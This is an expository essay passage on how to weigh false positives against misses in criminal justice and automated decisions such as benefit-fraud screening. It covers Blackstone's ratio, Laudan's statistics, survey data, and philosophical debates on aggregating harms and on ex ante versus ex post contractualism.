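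Jeremy Bentham complained that writers competed for applause by raising the number of guilty people they would let go to spare one innocent person, and that this would end with a rule under which nobody could be punished. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen compared the ten-to-one version to giving soldiers bad guns because it is better to miss ten enemies than to hit one friend. He thought it was a mistake to look for a single number, because "everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing", and something also depends on how the innocent man came under suspicion.

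### The case for a high ratio

The best argument for weighting false convictions heavily is that the state itself does the harm. A court that convicts an innocent person injures someone the state had a duty to leave alone, whereas if it acquits a guilty person who then attacks somebody, the attacker chose to do it. *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System* (Findley, 2018) quotes the nineteenth-century reformer Samuel Romilly, who wrote that when the guilty escape "the Law has merely failed", but that when it punishes the innocent it "creates the very evil it was to cure". *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free* (Uhl, 2023) reports the scholar Halvorsen's comparison that the law deals far more harshly with someone who throws a man into the water than with a passer-by who fails to rescue him, though the man drowns in both cases.

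According to Findley, the law professor Paul Cassell objects that protecting people from crime has become a special responsibility of government too. Findley answers that doctors have a special responsibility to care for their patients, yet their first duty is to do no harm. This analogy ranks avoiding harm above providing protection without showing by how much, so it supports treating a false accusation as worse than a missed offender, but not specifically ten times worse.

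Another argument for treating false accusations as worse is that punishment is severe. A conviction can take away someone's liberty and, in some places, their life. Kaplow has replied that high stakes make mistaken acquittals worse by the same factor, so the balance between the two errors doesn't change. Epps quotes this reply in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, his later answer to his critics. The reply works when the penalty grows with the crime, but it works less well for the benefit agency, because a poor claimant suffers just as much from losing her income whether the agency suspects her of hiding $50 or $5,000.

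False convictions may also damage trust in the law. John Adams, the future US president, argued in 1770 while defending British soldiers charged with murder that if courts condemn innocent people, everyone else will conclude that it makes no difference whether they behave well or badly. The US Supreme Court had a similar worry in 1970 when it held that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases, because a weaker standard would leave people unsure whether courts were condemning the innocent. But people may also lose trust when they see obvious offenders go free, so this argument depends on what the public thinks about the two errors.

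### Laudan's comparison of risks

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued that scholars worry too much about false convictions because they overlook the victims of people who should have been convicted. *The Law's Flaws* (Walen 2017), a review of Laudan's 2016 book, gives his figures. Each year, an ordinary American has about a 1 in 22,700 risk of being falsely convicted of a violent crime, and about a 1 in 2,300 risk of becoming the victim of a violent offender whom the system wrongly let go, either by dropping charges or by acquittal at trial. Laudan estimates that the offenders wrongly released in a single year commit 112,000 violent felonies. That is about 4.7 times his count of 24,000 victims of false convictions, which includes people harmed by the real offenders who stayed free.

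*Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Laudan, 2018) derives a standard of proof from this comparison. A repeat violent offender who is wrongly acquitted will commit about 1.2 serious crimes in the three years he would otherwise have spent in prison, so a false acquittal counts as 1.2 harms. A false conviction counts as 2.2 harms, one to the person convicted and 1.2 from the real offender, who remains free. A false conviction is therefore about 1.8 times as harmful as a false acquittal, which means convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 65%. First-time offenders reoffend about a third as often, so wrongly acquitting one causes 0.4 harms, and the threshold rises to 85%. Laudan would therefore keep proof beyond reasonable doubt for first-time offenders and use the weaker standard of "clear and convincing evidence" for repeat offenders.

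Laudan also considers a small change in the standard of proof. If 3% of convictions are false, about 32 guilty people are convicted for each innocent one. He estimates that a slightly higher standard would spare 1,000 innocent people but free 40,000 guilty ones, who would go on to victimize 48,000 people. The 40,000 looks too high, because a higher standard frees the people with the weakest cases against them. If the present standard is about 90%, those people are about 90% likely to be guilty, so sparing 1,000 innocent people would free about 9,000 guilty ones. Even this would mean 10,800 more crimes to avoid 2,200 harms, so his conclusion still holds if his weights are right.

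The most important weight is the "1" Laudan gives to the person wrongly convicted, which treats a false conviction as no worse than one serious violent crime. A false conviction would have to be 9.6 times as bad as that crime to bring the threshold back to 90%. Walen puts the average sentence for a violent crime at 7.6 years, though Laudan points out that many prisoners leave early and that 38% of armed robberies cause serious injury. Plenty of people would rather be robbed ten times than spend several years in prison for a crime they did not commit, but nobody would rather be murdered. So Laudan's statistics cannot settle the standard of proof without a judgment about how bad wrongful imprisonment is.

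Critics have also attacked Laudan's numbers. *In Defence of Reasonable Doubt* argues that he greatly overestimates people's risk of becoming victims, underestimates the costs of false convictions and uses a mistaken formula. Findley denies that anyone can count false acquittals reliably. Dei Vecchi argues in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* that Laudan is inconsistent. Laudan had long complained that "beyond reasonable doubt" is too vague and subjective to be a real standard of proof, which makes it hard to see how he can blame it for a particular number of false acquittals.

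In *Comment on Laudan*, Koppl (2018) shows what happens when a criminal record both makes jurors more suspicious and lowers the standard of proof. Suppose jurors think, from the record alone, that the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty. With a standard of 70%, they should convict even if the rest of the evidence has a likelihood ratio of only 0.58, which points towards innocence. With a standard of 90%, they would need a ratio of at least 2.25. The police would also have more reason to pin unsolved crimes on people with records, because they would be the easiest to convict. A benefit agency that used a lower threshold for anyone it had penalized before would face the same problem, and one early mistake could lead to several more.

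Walen's objection is more basic. He takes Laudan's totals seriously because he thinks causing harm is only slightly worse than allowing it. But he argues that criminal courts exist to hold people to account for what they did, and that a court should not declare someone guilty because locking him up would be useful. Cassell (2018), in *Tradeoffs Between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, considers Laudan's proposal unconstitutional but suggests a way to get most of its benefits. Courts could put violent offenders on long parole and treat a new crime as a breach of parole, which already requires less proof than a conviction. This would be lawful under the Supreme Court's precedents, though an innocent person on parole would face much the same risk of a mistake as under Laudan's plan.

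Laudan's method applies to the benefit agency better than his numbers do. He attributes more than half of the harm of a false conviction to the real offender staying free. When the agency wrongly accuses an honest claimant, there is usually no other culprit, because nobody committed fraud. But a missed fraudster may keep claiming for years, and the agency should count all of those payments as part of the cost of the miss.

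### Whether protecting the innocent can backfire

Epps argues that even if one false conviction is ten times as bad as one false acquittal, it does not follow that courts should lean strongly towards acquittal. A rule that seems right for a single trial can have bad effects once police, lawmakers and voters respond to it. Lawmakers may impose longer sentences to offset the lower chance of conviction, and innocent people who are convicted anyway will serve them. If the rule leads to more crime, there will be more trials and more chances to convict the wrong person, even if each trial is safer. A conviction may also carry more stigma where people believe that courts almost never convict the innocent, and voters who believe this have little reason to care how the system treats defendants.

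Three published replies dispute this account. In the first, *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* (2016), Johnson doubts that the principle causes these effects, since lawmakers and voters would have reasons to be harsh without it. He also argues that the principle promotes equality. If prosecutors could win weaker cases, they would bring more of them, and overworked public defenders would have even less time for each poor client, while wealthy defendants would still have good lawyers. Epps replies that prosecutors probably avoid difficult cases against wealthy people now, and that an easier standard might expose some of them to prosecution. He says he doesn't know which effect would be larger.

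John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur draw on research into happiness, which suggests that being convicted at all reduces a person's well-being far more than a longer sentence does. If so, the innocent people who escape conviction gain more than those still convicted lose through harsher sentences. Epps replies that the harm of a conviction depends partly on how reliable people think convictions are. Laura Appleman objects that criminal cases set the state against an individual and that any loss of protection would fall on the poor. Epps responds that she mostly asserts the principle instead of defending it.

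In his rejoinder, Epps concedes that his critics gave good reasons to think his analysis "incomplete and one-sided", and that he had not shown that the principle harms innocent defendants overall. He also thinks it would be premature to change the law. But he still argues that comparing the two errors in a single case is not enough to design a system.

It seems that making false accusations rarer can make each one more damaging, including in automated decisions. If a benefit agency advertises how rarely its software accuses honest people, landlords, employers and its own caseworkers may conclude that anyone it flags must be a fraudster. An honest claimant would then be less likely to be flagged but would suffer more if it happened. That possibility is a reason to monitor what happens to flagged people after launch, but a poor reason to accept more false positives at the start, when the harm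 of each one is plain and the benefit of less stigma is speculative.

### What the public thinks

Most Americans do not share Blackstone's view. Garrett and Mitchell's *Error Aversions and Due Process* (2023) found, in national surveys of more than 12,000 people, that a majority considered false convictions and false acquittals equally bad. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* puts the figure at 63%. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed, and at least half of respondents gave the two errors equal weight for crimes ranging from rape to drink-driving. Mock jurors who considered the errors equally bad, or false acquittals worse, were more likely to convict.

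Garrett, Mitchell and two colleagues have since run experiments with a nationally representative sample. In one, participants read about a burglary trial in which the defense lawyer either made a standard argument or reminded jurors of Blackstone's maxim. The reminder did not weaken the link between people's attitudes to error and their willingness to convict. The group also found that, in decisions made before a trial, these attitudes influenced whether people would identify a suspect as the culprit, but had little to do with whether they would call the police about a stranger trying a door handle at night.

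German respondents look much closer to Blackstone's view. Uhl analyzed a representative 2016 survey of 1,674 people. In it, 65% said convicting an innocent person was worse, 21% said letting a guilty person go was worse, and 14% could not say. People who had passed the Abitur, the university entrance exam, were less likely to consider a false acquittal worse (14%, against 24% of others). Uhl expected people to favor whichever error threatened them less, but women, foreigners and people on low incomes did not differ significantly from everyone else.

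Some of the gap between the two countries probably comes from how the questions were asked. The American surveys let people call the errors equally bad, whereas the German one asked which was worse. When the Cato Institute, an American think tank, asked people to choose between the two errors in 2016, 40% preferred 20,000 innocent people in prison to 20,000 guilty people free. Opinion also changes over time. Uhl cites an international study in which the share of people who thought it worse to convict the innocent fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points between 1985 and 2006.

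Uhl describes an experiment in which Nicholas Scurich asked participants to compare a false conviction with a false acquittal, first in the abstract and then as if they would suffer the consequences themselves. The experiment resembles John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. In the abstract, 85% considered a false conviction worse. When Scurich asked whether they would rather be wrongly convicted or be the victim of someone wrongly acquitted, the share more averse to the false conviction fell to 75%. In total, 26% of participants changed their answer, so about 18% must have switched towards accepting a false conviction and 8% the other way. But the personal choice was between a day in prison and a physical assault, and Uhl points out that many acquitted offenders never attack anyone again. A choice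 between a year in prison and a small chance of assault might have produced the opposite shift.

Asking people for a number does not help much either. In Dutch and American studies that asked for one, the more serious the crime, the fewer guilty defendants people were willing to free to save one innocent person. This fits Stephen's view that the ratio depends on what the guilty have done, and is hard to reconcile with a single ratio for all crimes.

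None of these answers should go straight into the threshold formula. With a cost ratio of 1, courts would convict anyone more than 50% likely to be guilty. Few of the 63% would probably accept that, and many may have meant only that both errors are serious. A majority also can't settle what the state owes the people it wrongly accuses, especially if most voters never expect to be among them. Volokh ends with the story of a Chinese law professor who asked "Better for whom?" after hearing a British lawyer boast that it was better for 99 guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be executed.

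The surveys show that an agency cannot defend a ratio of ten by saying the public wants it. They also suggest that telling caseworkers to protect the innocent may not be enough, since a reminder to do so had no effect on mock jurors. Software applies whatever ratio its designers used to set the threshold, so the designers need to state and justify that ratio.

### Ratios outside criminal law

Courts have used lower ratios outside criminal trials. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), which concerned confining mentally ill people to hospital, the US Supreme Court refused to treat a wrongful confinement as much worse than a wrongful release. It reasoned that a seriously ill person who goes without treatment is not really free, and that family and friends can help to correct a wrongful confinement. Volokh reports that a federal appeals court concluded in 1992 that the ratio for such cases might be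 lower than ten but was still above one, "perhaps three or five". Ratios of three and five give thresholds of 75% and 83%.

The same reasoning can be applied to automated decisions. The ratios in this table are illustrations, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| Decision | Harm of a false positive | Harm of a miss | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a benefit | An honest claimant cannot pay for rent or food | The public pays a fraudulent claim | 10 | 91% |
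| Closing a bank account | A customer cannot receive wages or pay bills | A criminal moves stolen money | 5 | 83% |
| Removing a post | A lawful post disappears | Readers see a harmful post | 0.5 to 20 | 33% to 95% |
| Calling a patient back after a cancer scan | A healthy person has another test and some worry | A treatable cancer grows | 0.02 | 2% |

Stopping a benefit is the closest of these to punishment. The state inflicts the harm, the claimant may have no savings, and the agency can often recover money from a fraudster it catches later. Romilly's argument is weaker when a bank closes an account, because a company is acting rather than the state and the customer may be able to use another bank. But a fraudster the bank misses can take a victim's savings, and the victim has no say in how much risk the bank takes. The ratio would be far lower for holding a single payment overnight.

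No single ratio suits all posts. Leaving up a message that urges a crowd to attack a named person could be worse than removing a harmless joke by mistake, which would put the ratio below one. Removing accurate criticism of a candidate the day before an election may do much more harm than leaving up an insult. A platform that uses one threshold for all its rules will therefore have the wrong threshold for some of them.

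Cancer screening reverses Blackstone's preference. Uhl notes that designers of many widely used medical tests put detecting every case ahead of avoiding false alarms. Both errors harm the same patient, so nobody suffers for someone else's benefit, and she can decide which risk she prefers. But giving false alarms so little weight is appropriate only when they lead to nothing more than an extra test. If a hospital operated based on the scan alone, a healthy woman could lose a breast because of a false positive, so false alarms would need far more weight.

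Since the ratio depends on what happens after a flag, a decision-maker who is unsure can choose a milder action. Teichman (2018) argues that criminal law already does something similar by attaching lighter punishments to offenses that carry a higher risk of error. A benefit agency could ask for documents at a 10% probability of fraud, delay part of a payment at 75% and stop the benefit only above 91%. But officials may then find it easy to impose small penalties on a great many people whom they could never prove guilty.

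### What the ratio does to the agency's choice

Suppose the agency stops payment on every claim its system flags, and each missed fraudster counts as one unit of harm. If a false accusation is equally harmful, the 99,000 false positives and 10,000 misses add up to 109,000 units. The total rises to 1,000,000 if a false accusation is 10 times as harmful as a miss, and to 9,910,000 if it is 100 times as harmful. Without screening, the agency would miss all 100,000 fraudulent claims but accuse no one falsely, so the harm would be 100,000 units in every case. Screening therefore does more harm than no screening, even if the two errors are equally harmful.

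The result changes if a higher threshold means the system catches only 60% of fraud but wrongly flags just 0.05% of honest claims.

| Policy | False positives | Misses | Total cost at ratio 1 | At ratio 10 | At ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Current setting | 99,000 | 10,000 | 109,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,910,000 |
| Stricter setting | 4,950 | 40,000 | 44,950 | 89,500 | 535,000 |

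The stricter setting is the best of the three at ratios of 1 and 10, but above a ratio of about 12, the agency should not stop payments on a flag at all. Franklin's ratio of 100 is well above that point. People who accept Hale's ratio of five or Blackstone's ten can therefore support the same policy. The agency only needs to decide whether wrongly stopping an honest person's benefit is more than about 12 times as bad as missing a fraudster.

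## Deciding whether many small harms add up to a large one

The benefit agency adds up harms to different people, so a large enough number of small losses can equal one very large loss. Philosophers call this aggregation, and it matters most for errors that are trivial for each person but affect almost everyone.

Suppose an AI security check wrongly flags a billion phone users as bots, and each of them spends 30 seconds proving otherwise. Together they lose 30 billion seconds, or about 950 years. If faulty software led to 95 innocent people being imprisoned for ten years each, they would also lose 950 years in total. The two errors are equal in lost time, though few of the phone users would remember the delay a week later.

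In *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, Rüger (2020) sets out the three main positions on whether smaller harms to many people can together outweigh a larger harm to one person. Full aggregation holds that they can, however grave the larger harm is, if enough people suffer the smaller one. Non-aggregation holds that no number of smaller harms can outweigh the larger one. Limited aggregation allows smaller harms to be added together only when each is close enough in size to the larger one.

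### The case for adding everything up

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough mild headaches would be worse than one death. Some number of severe mutilations would be worse than one death, a larger number of slightly lesser injuries would be worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. "Worse than" seems to be transitive, meaning that if the headaches are worse than the sprains, and the sprains are worse than the broken ankles, then the headaches are worse than the broken ankles. If so, the headaches are also worse than the death.

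Suppose a software error keeps one innocent person in custody for a year. It would arguably be worse to hold three people for six months each, and worse still to hold nine people for three months each. If each step halves the time and triples the number of people, then after 20 steps about 3.5 billion people lose 30 seconds each. Anyone who thinks that no number of 30-second delays could be worse than the year in custody has to reject at least one step, however many people it adds. They might have to say, for example, that no number of people held for six days could be worse than 243 people held for eleven days.

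Norcross thinks death is the most likely place for such a break, but he finds even that hard to believe, because it would mean that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. The alternative is to deny that "worse than" is transitive. He imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. If the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the broken legs, and the death worse than the headaches, then each option is worse than one of the others.

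Carlson (2008) replies in *Aggregating harms* that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. Such chains are generally weak because ever smaller steps might never reach headaches, just as repeatedly halving a distance never brings it to zero. The custody example avoids this problem because it needs only 20 steps. The remaining question is whether every step makes things worse.

Norcross also argues that most people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year, yet few people think the United States has a duty to impose one. Carlson calls the analogy dubious. One difference is that drivers share both the risk and the convenience, whereas a person wrongly sent to prison gains nothing from the time other people save. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) argues more directly from risk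 that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, and better for them to run that risk than for them all to have headaches.

A more formal argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published a theorem in 1955. He assumed that individuals and society both follow the standard rules for rational choice under uncertainty, and that society is impartial. He also assumed that society prefers any option that gives someone better prospects and nobody worse ones. It follows that the value of an outcome X is the sum of its values for each person:

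U(X) = u₁(X) + u₂(X) + … + uₙ(X)

If harms are simply added up, a billion tiny ones can outweigh one large one. Rüger argues that the best way to resist this conclusion is to care about equality, because an egalitarian might reject an option that improves everyone's prospects but is certain to leave some people much worse off than others. If he is right, someone who refuses to add up small harms has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

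### Small harms that fall on the same person

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each used to torment one victim by pressing a button a thousand times. Each press increased the pain too little for the victim to notice. Now each torturer presses a button only once, which increases the pain of all thousand victims by one unnoticeable step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and concludes that they are still acting wrongly, because of what they do together.

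The example shows that an effect can matter even if nobody can feel it. It doesn't show that harms to different people add up, since every victim ends up in severe pain. Similarly, if a thousand companies each ran a security check that cost the same woman 30 seconds a day, she would lose eight hours and 20 minutes a day. Each company could truthfully call its check trivial, but her loss is serious on every view of aggregation because one person bears all of it.

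A step too small to notice can still do harm. Norcross discusses Warren Quinn's puzzle about a man attached to a device with 1,001 settings, who receives $10,000 each time he turns up the current by one setting. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, but at the top he would give back all the money to escape the pain. Norcross answers that some of the steps must make a real difference, since the man isn't screaming at all at zero and is screaming a lot at 1,000. For the same reason, a lack of complaints about one more delay doesn't show that the delay is harmless.

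### The case against adding across people

The best-known case against aggregation is the Transmitter Room, from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, while waiting for the match to end would leave him in pain for up to an hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. A billion viewers would together lose about 28,500 years of football, 30 times the total for the security check.

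On Scanlon's theory, an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and each person may object only on her own behalf. Each viewer can complain only of missing 15 minutes of football, which is much less serious than Jones's complaint. No one can complain of missing 28,500 years of football, because that is the viewers' combined loss and no single person suffers it.

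John Taurek's 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?* considers a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. He argued that many people's mild headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone, and that five deaths are likewise no greater a loss to any one person than a single death.

Both arguments rest on an idea that philosophers call the separateness of persons. It makes sense for a patient to accept a painful injection that will spare her worse pain later, because she benefits. But when one person suffers so that others gain, their gains don't make up for her loss. Defenders of aggregation answer that they take separate people seriously by counting each one, while a rule based only on the worst-off person gives everyone else no weight.

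This answer has some force, because strictly refusing to aggregate has odd results. If one version of the security check delayed a single user by 60 seconds and another delayed a billion users by 30 seconds each, a strict non-aggregationist would have to choose the second. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, considers it implausible to let a billion people become paralyzed to save one life. Taurek's view is stranger still, since it gives a court no reason to prefer software that wrongly imprisons ten people to software that wrongly imprisons a hundred others. Scanlon himself rejects Taurek's coin toss because it fails to give each person's claim the same moral force.

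### Counting only harms of similar size

Many people would let one person die to save enough others from paralysis, but not to cure any number of headaches. Frances Kamm, Scanlon and other philosophers explain this by saying that a smaller harm is "relevant" to a larger one only if the two are close enough in seriousness. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a rule:

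1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Two people's claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. The right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

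Voorhoeve decides whether a smaller harm can count against a larger one by asking whether someone could permissibly avoid the smaller harm herself instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. She may refuse to lose both legs to save a stranger's life, so the loss of legs can count against a death. She may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, or let a stranger go to prison to avoid a 30-second delay. The delays of a billion phone users therefore count for nothing against one wrongful imprisonment.

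Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, report three experiments with 383 participants on whether ordinary people think this way. The pair of judgments behind limited aggregation was widespread. Participants also widely shared Kamm's view that when we can save only one of two dying people, the chance to also cure a third person's sore throat should not decide whom we save. But the point at which participants allowed people to favor themselves did not significantly correlate with their judgments about which harms are relevant to which. This counts against Voorhoeve's test as an account of how people think, though the test could still be the right one to use.

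Limited aggregation is also hard to turn into policy. Kneer and Viehoff mention the criticism that it leaves open how many cases of paraplegia outweigh a death, and which harms are relevant to which others. Full aggregation also requires exchange rates between harms, but not a cutoff below which a harm stops counting.

### Inconsistent verdicts and the replies

Tomlin found that Voorhoeve's fourth step is ambiguous when the people on each side face harms of different sizes. Suppose saving ten people from a severe impairment only just outweighs saving one person from death. Then one person facing a mild impairment joins the dying person's side, and a billion people facing the same impairment join the other side. Mild impairments are relevant to severe ones but not to death, so if we compare each claim with the strongest claim on the opposite side, the mild impairment on the dying person's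 side counts and the billion on the other side don't. The decision then tips towards the dying person's side, even though it gained one person and the other side gained a billion.

Comparing every claim instead with the strongest one on either side also goes wrong. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew going to save 100 people from mild impairments, which together outweigh the severe impairments of ten people elsewhere. The crew then learns that someone among the hundred is dying. Because mild impairments are not relevant to death, the mild impairments no longer count, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the one death. On this view, the crew must therefore turn around, even though it could have saved the dying person and the rest of the hundred together. Tomlin gave up the view because of such cases. They matter for AI because any two versions of a system are likely to produce different mixtures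 of grave and trivial errors.

In *The relevance view*, Mann replies by defending the comparison with the strongest opposing claim, and Mann (2026) develops the defense further. Anyone who accepts this defense must also accept that two people with identical claims can count differently because of who holds the opposing claims.

Rüger proposes instead that we help one person if she has much more at stake than anyone whose interests conflict with hers, and otherwise add everything up. This avoids both of Tomlin's problems. But suppose we can either save two people from death or save one other person from death and cure a great many sore throats. Since someone faces death on each side, we add everything up under Rüger's rule, and enough sore throats outweigh the extra life. Rüger accepts this result, but it is a large concession for a policy that affects millions of people. Almost every option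 will leave someone badly harmed, so the rule would work much like full aggregation.

In 2018 the philosopher Joe Horton raised another problem, about combining groups. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, gives a version with numbers. Suppose four lost limbs are as bad as one death, and lost fingers are relevant to paraplegia but not to death. A hospital should then save five people's limbs before one person's life, and enough people's fingers, say 1,000, before saving 100 people from paraplegia. Now suppose the hospital faces a single choice. It can help either the dying person and the 100 facing paraplegia, or the five losing limbs and the 1,000 losing fingers. Hart thinks it should help the dying person and the 100, even though it should have helped the other group in each of the separate choices.

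Hart argues that every form of limited aggregation sometimes produces such reversals, and that they are acceptable. He thinks we should match each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. After the merger, the 100 cases of paraplegia cancel out the five lost limbs. Nothing is left that can outweigh the death, so the lost fingers never count.

Horton objects that the right choice could then depend on the length of someone's arms. A person who can reach only one pair of buttons at a time makes two separate choices, while a person who can reach both pairs makes one combined choice. Hart replies that the test is whether one choice restricts the other. By this reasoning, a government that can buy fraud software and border software separately should judge each on its own, but if the supplier sells them only as a package, it should judge the package. Hart's reply is consistent, but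 it means a supplier's sales terms could determine whose injuries count, which would be hard to justify to the people injured.

Repeated choices cause similar trouble. Under limited aggregation, an official could leave one person to die in order to save many people's arms, and later give up those arms to save far more fingers. She would end up letting someone die to save fingers, which limited aggregation would not have allowed as a direct choice. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues from cases involving risk that no limited view can be adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, answers that the same conflict arises without risk, and that the fault lies in Horton's principles for judging a series of choices. Tomlin suggests applying the rule to a whole policy instead of to each decision. That seems right for software, because its operator may update it many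 times and justify each update only by comparison with the last.

### Three AI errors compared

Suppose a government can correct only one of three errors. A security check delays a billion people by 30 seconds each. A fraud filter wrongly closes 20,000 bank accounts for a month, which is as bad for each customer as losing 100 hours to delays. A faulty face match sends ten innocent people to prison for a year, which is as bad for each of them as losing ten years to delays. These equivalences are invented, and the table is based on the assumption that a closed account is serious enough to be weighed against a year in prison.

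| Error | Total harm in lost years | Priority under full aggregation | Under limited aggregation | Under non-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 950 | First | Third | Third |
| Closed accounts | 228 | Second | First | Second |
| Imprisonment | 100 | Third | Second | First |

If a closed account is not relevant to a year in prison, limited aggregation gives the same order of priority as non-aggregation. By Voorhoeve's test, most customers would probably be morally required to give up their accounts for a month to spare a stranger a year in prison, so the prisoners would come first. But a customer who would lose her home by doing so might be entitled to refuse.

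All three views put the prisoners first if a year in prison is more than 95 times as bad as losing a year to delays. That ratio is plausible, because waiting half a minute usually does a phone user very little harm, while a prisoner may lose his job, his home and contact with his children. The total of 950 years overstates the harm of the delay because it counts half a minute of waiting as half a minute taken from someone's life. Still, a full aggregationist would have to put the phone users first if the delay affected enough of them.

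Even a full aggregationist may have another reason to put the prisoners first. Tomlin points out that someone can add up claims when deciding whom to save and still believe in strict limits on harming people. The state itself locks up the ten innocent people, so it would stop harming them by correcting the face match, and that may be more urgent than saving other people time.

The government may also be able to split its budget. In one of Tomlin's examples, a hospital has $1 million, enough for two life-saving operations at $500,000 each or a billion headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. Voorhoeve's rule does not strictly apply, because the hospital could help any two of these patients together. Similarly, if correcting the face match is cheap, the government can do that first and spend the rest on the other errors. Once the prisoners are free, respect for them is no reason to ignore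 the delays.

Full and limited aggregation can disagree about whether the benefit agency should stop payments at all when the system flags a claim. At the stricter setting, the system stops 60,000 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. With a cost ratio of 10, full aggregation favors using it, because it prevents 60,000 units of harm and causes 49,500. But suppose each fraudulent claim costs $2,000, shared equally among 40 million taxpayers. The system then saves each taxpayer $3, and losing $3 is nowhere near as serious as being unable to pay the rent. Under limited aggregation, no number of such savings could justify stopping even one honest claim, so no finite cost ratio would be high enough to represent this view.

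The answer changes if fraud drains a fixed fund and leaves other poor claimants without money. Their losses would be similar in size to those of the honest people whose payments the agency stops, so limited aggregation would count both. The agency therefore needs to know who loses money to missed fraud before choosing a cost ratio.

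## Justifying a rule that is certain to wrong someone

At the stricter setting, each honest claimant has a one in 2,000 chance of wrongly losing her payments. Most people would accept a risk of that size for a modest gain. But with 9.9 million honest claimants, the agency knows before it starts that about 4,950 of them will wrongly lose their payments. It could tell one of them that her risk was very small, but she could answer that somebody was bound to end up in her position and the agency went ahead anyway.

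Philosophers have argued about this puzzle mostly within contractualism, the family of theories that includes Scanlon's. Contractualists judge a policy by the strongest objection any one person has to it. Ex ante contractualists measure each person's objection by the prospects the policy gives them beforehand, while ex post contractualists measure it by the harm they end up with.

### Prospects before anyone is harmed

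Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes the case on which Johann Frick, a leading defender of the ex ante view, bases his argument. A virus will kill a million children unless a government produces one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyzes one leg in each. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The third fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by a genetic peculiarity.

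The second and third vaccines would each leave about 1,000 children dead, but Frick ranks the second best and the third worst. He multiplies each harm by its probability for each child. If a full life is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine gives every child an expected value of 8 and the second gives 9.99. Every parent thinking only of their own child would choose the second. The government could therefore tell each child afterwards that it had done what was best for her. It could not say this to the 1,000 named children whom the third vaccine was certain to kill.

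The argument is attractive because nobody's interests conflict at the time of the choice, but it also permits a great many deaths. Even if the second vaccine killed 19% of the children, or 190,000, it would still be better for each child than the first on the same scale of values.

Ex ante reasoning also seems to support some terrible rules. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses a rule under which a government picks a few people at random and forces them into painful and dangerous medical experiments. The rule might improve everyone's prospects, since new treatments would help nearly everybody and the chance of selection would be tiny. Frick rejects such rules using a "decomposition test". If a policy has several stages, the people who carry it out must be able to justify each action to everyone at the time they take it. Once the government has chosen its subjects,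 it cannot justify the experiments to them, so the rule fails the test.

A benefit agency also acts in stages. It first switches on the software, which gives every honest claimant a one-in-2,000 risk, and later stops a particular person's payments. By Frick's test, the agency can't justify stopping them by citing the one-in-2,000 risk. About 92% of the claims it stops at the stricter setting are fraudulent, so it has to explain to that person why an 8% chance of being wrong is low enough.

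### Harms after the event

Ex post contractualists would choose the first vaccine. The second is practically certain to kill at least one child, who will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralyzed leg. They think it makes no difference that nobody knows yet which child will die.

Suikkanen retells an example by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that counts against ex ante contractualism. A hundred laborers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to step on it. Only you can remove the mine, but you would catch pneumonia doing so. The injury from the mine would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia, but each laborer has only a 1% risk of it, so beforehand each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours. An ex ante contractualist would therefore let you leave the mine in place, but most people would think you should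 remove it.

Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that the ex ante view does too little to keep contractualists from adding up harms to different people, and that the ex post view forbids too much. If people judge a rule beforehand and its risks fall evenly, each will prefer the rule with the best average result, which is roughly the one with the greatest total benefit. If they judge the rule by what happens to them, somebody will reject almost any rule that allows risk. Few of us would agree to die so that others could avoid chicken pox or have a new bridge.

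This second charge is serious for any policy that decides millions of cases. An ex post contractualist cannot simply ask the benefit agency for better software, because even a system that flagged one honest claim in a million would flag about ten honest people.

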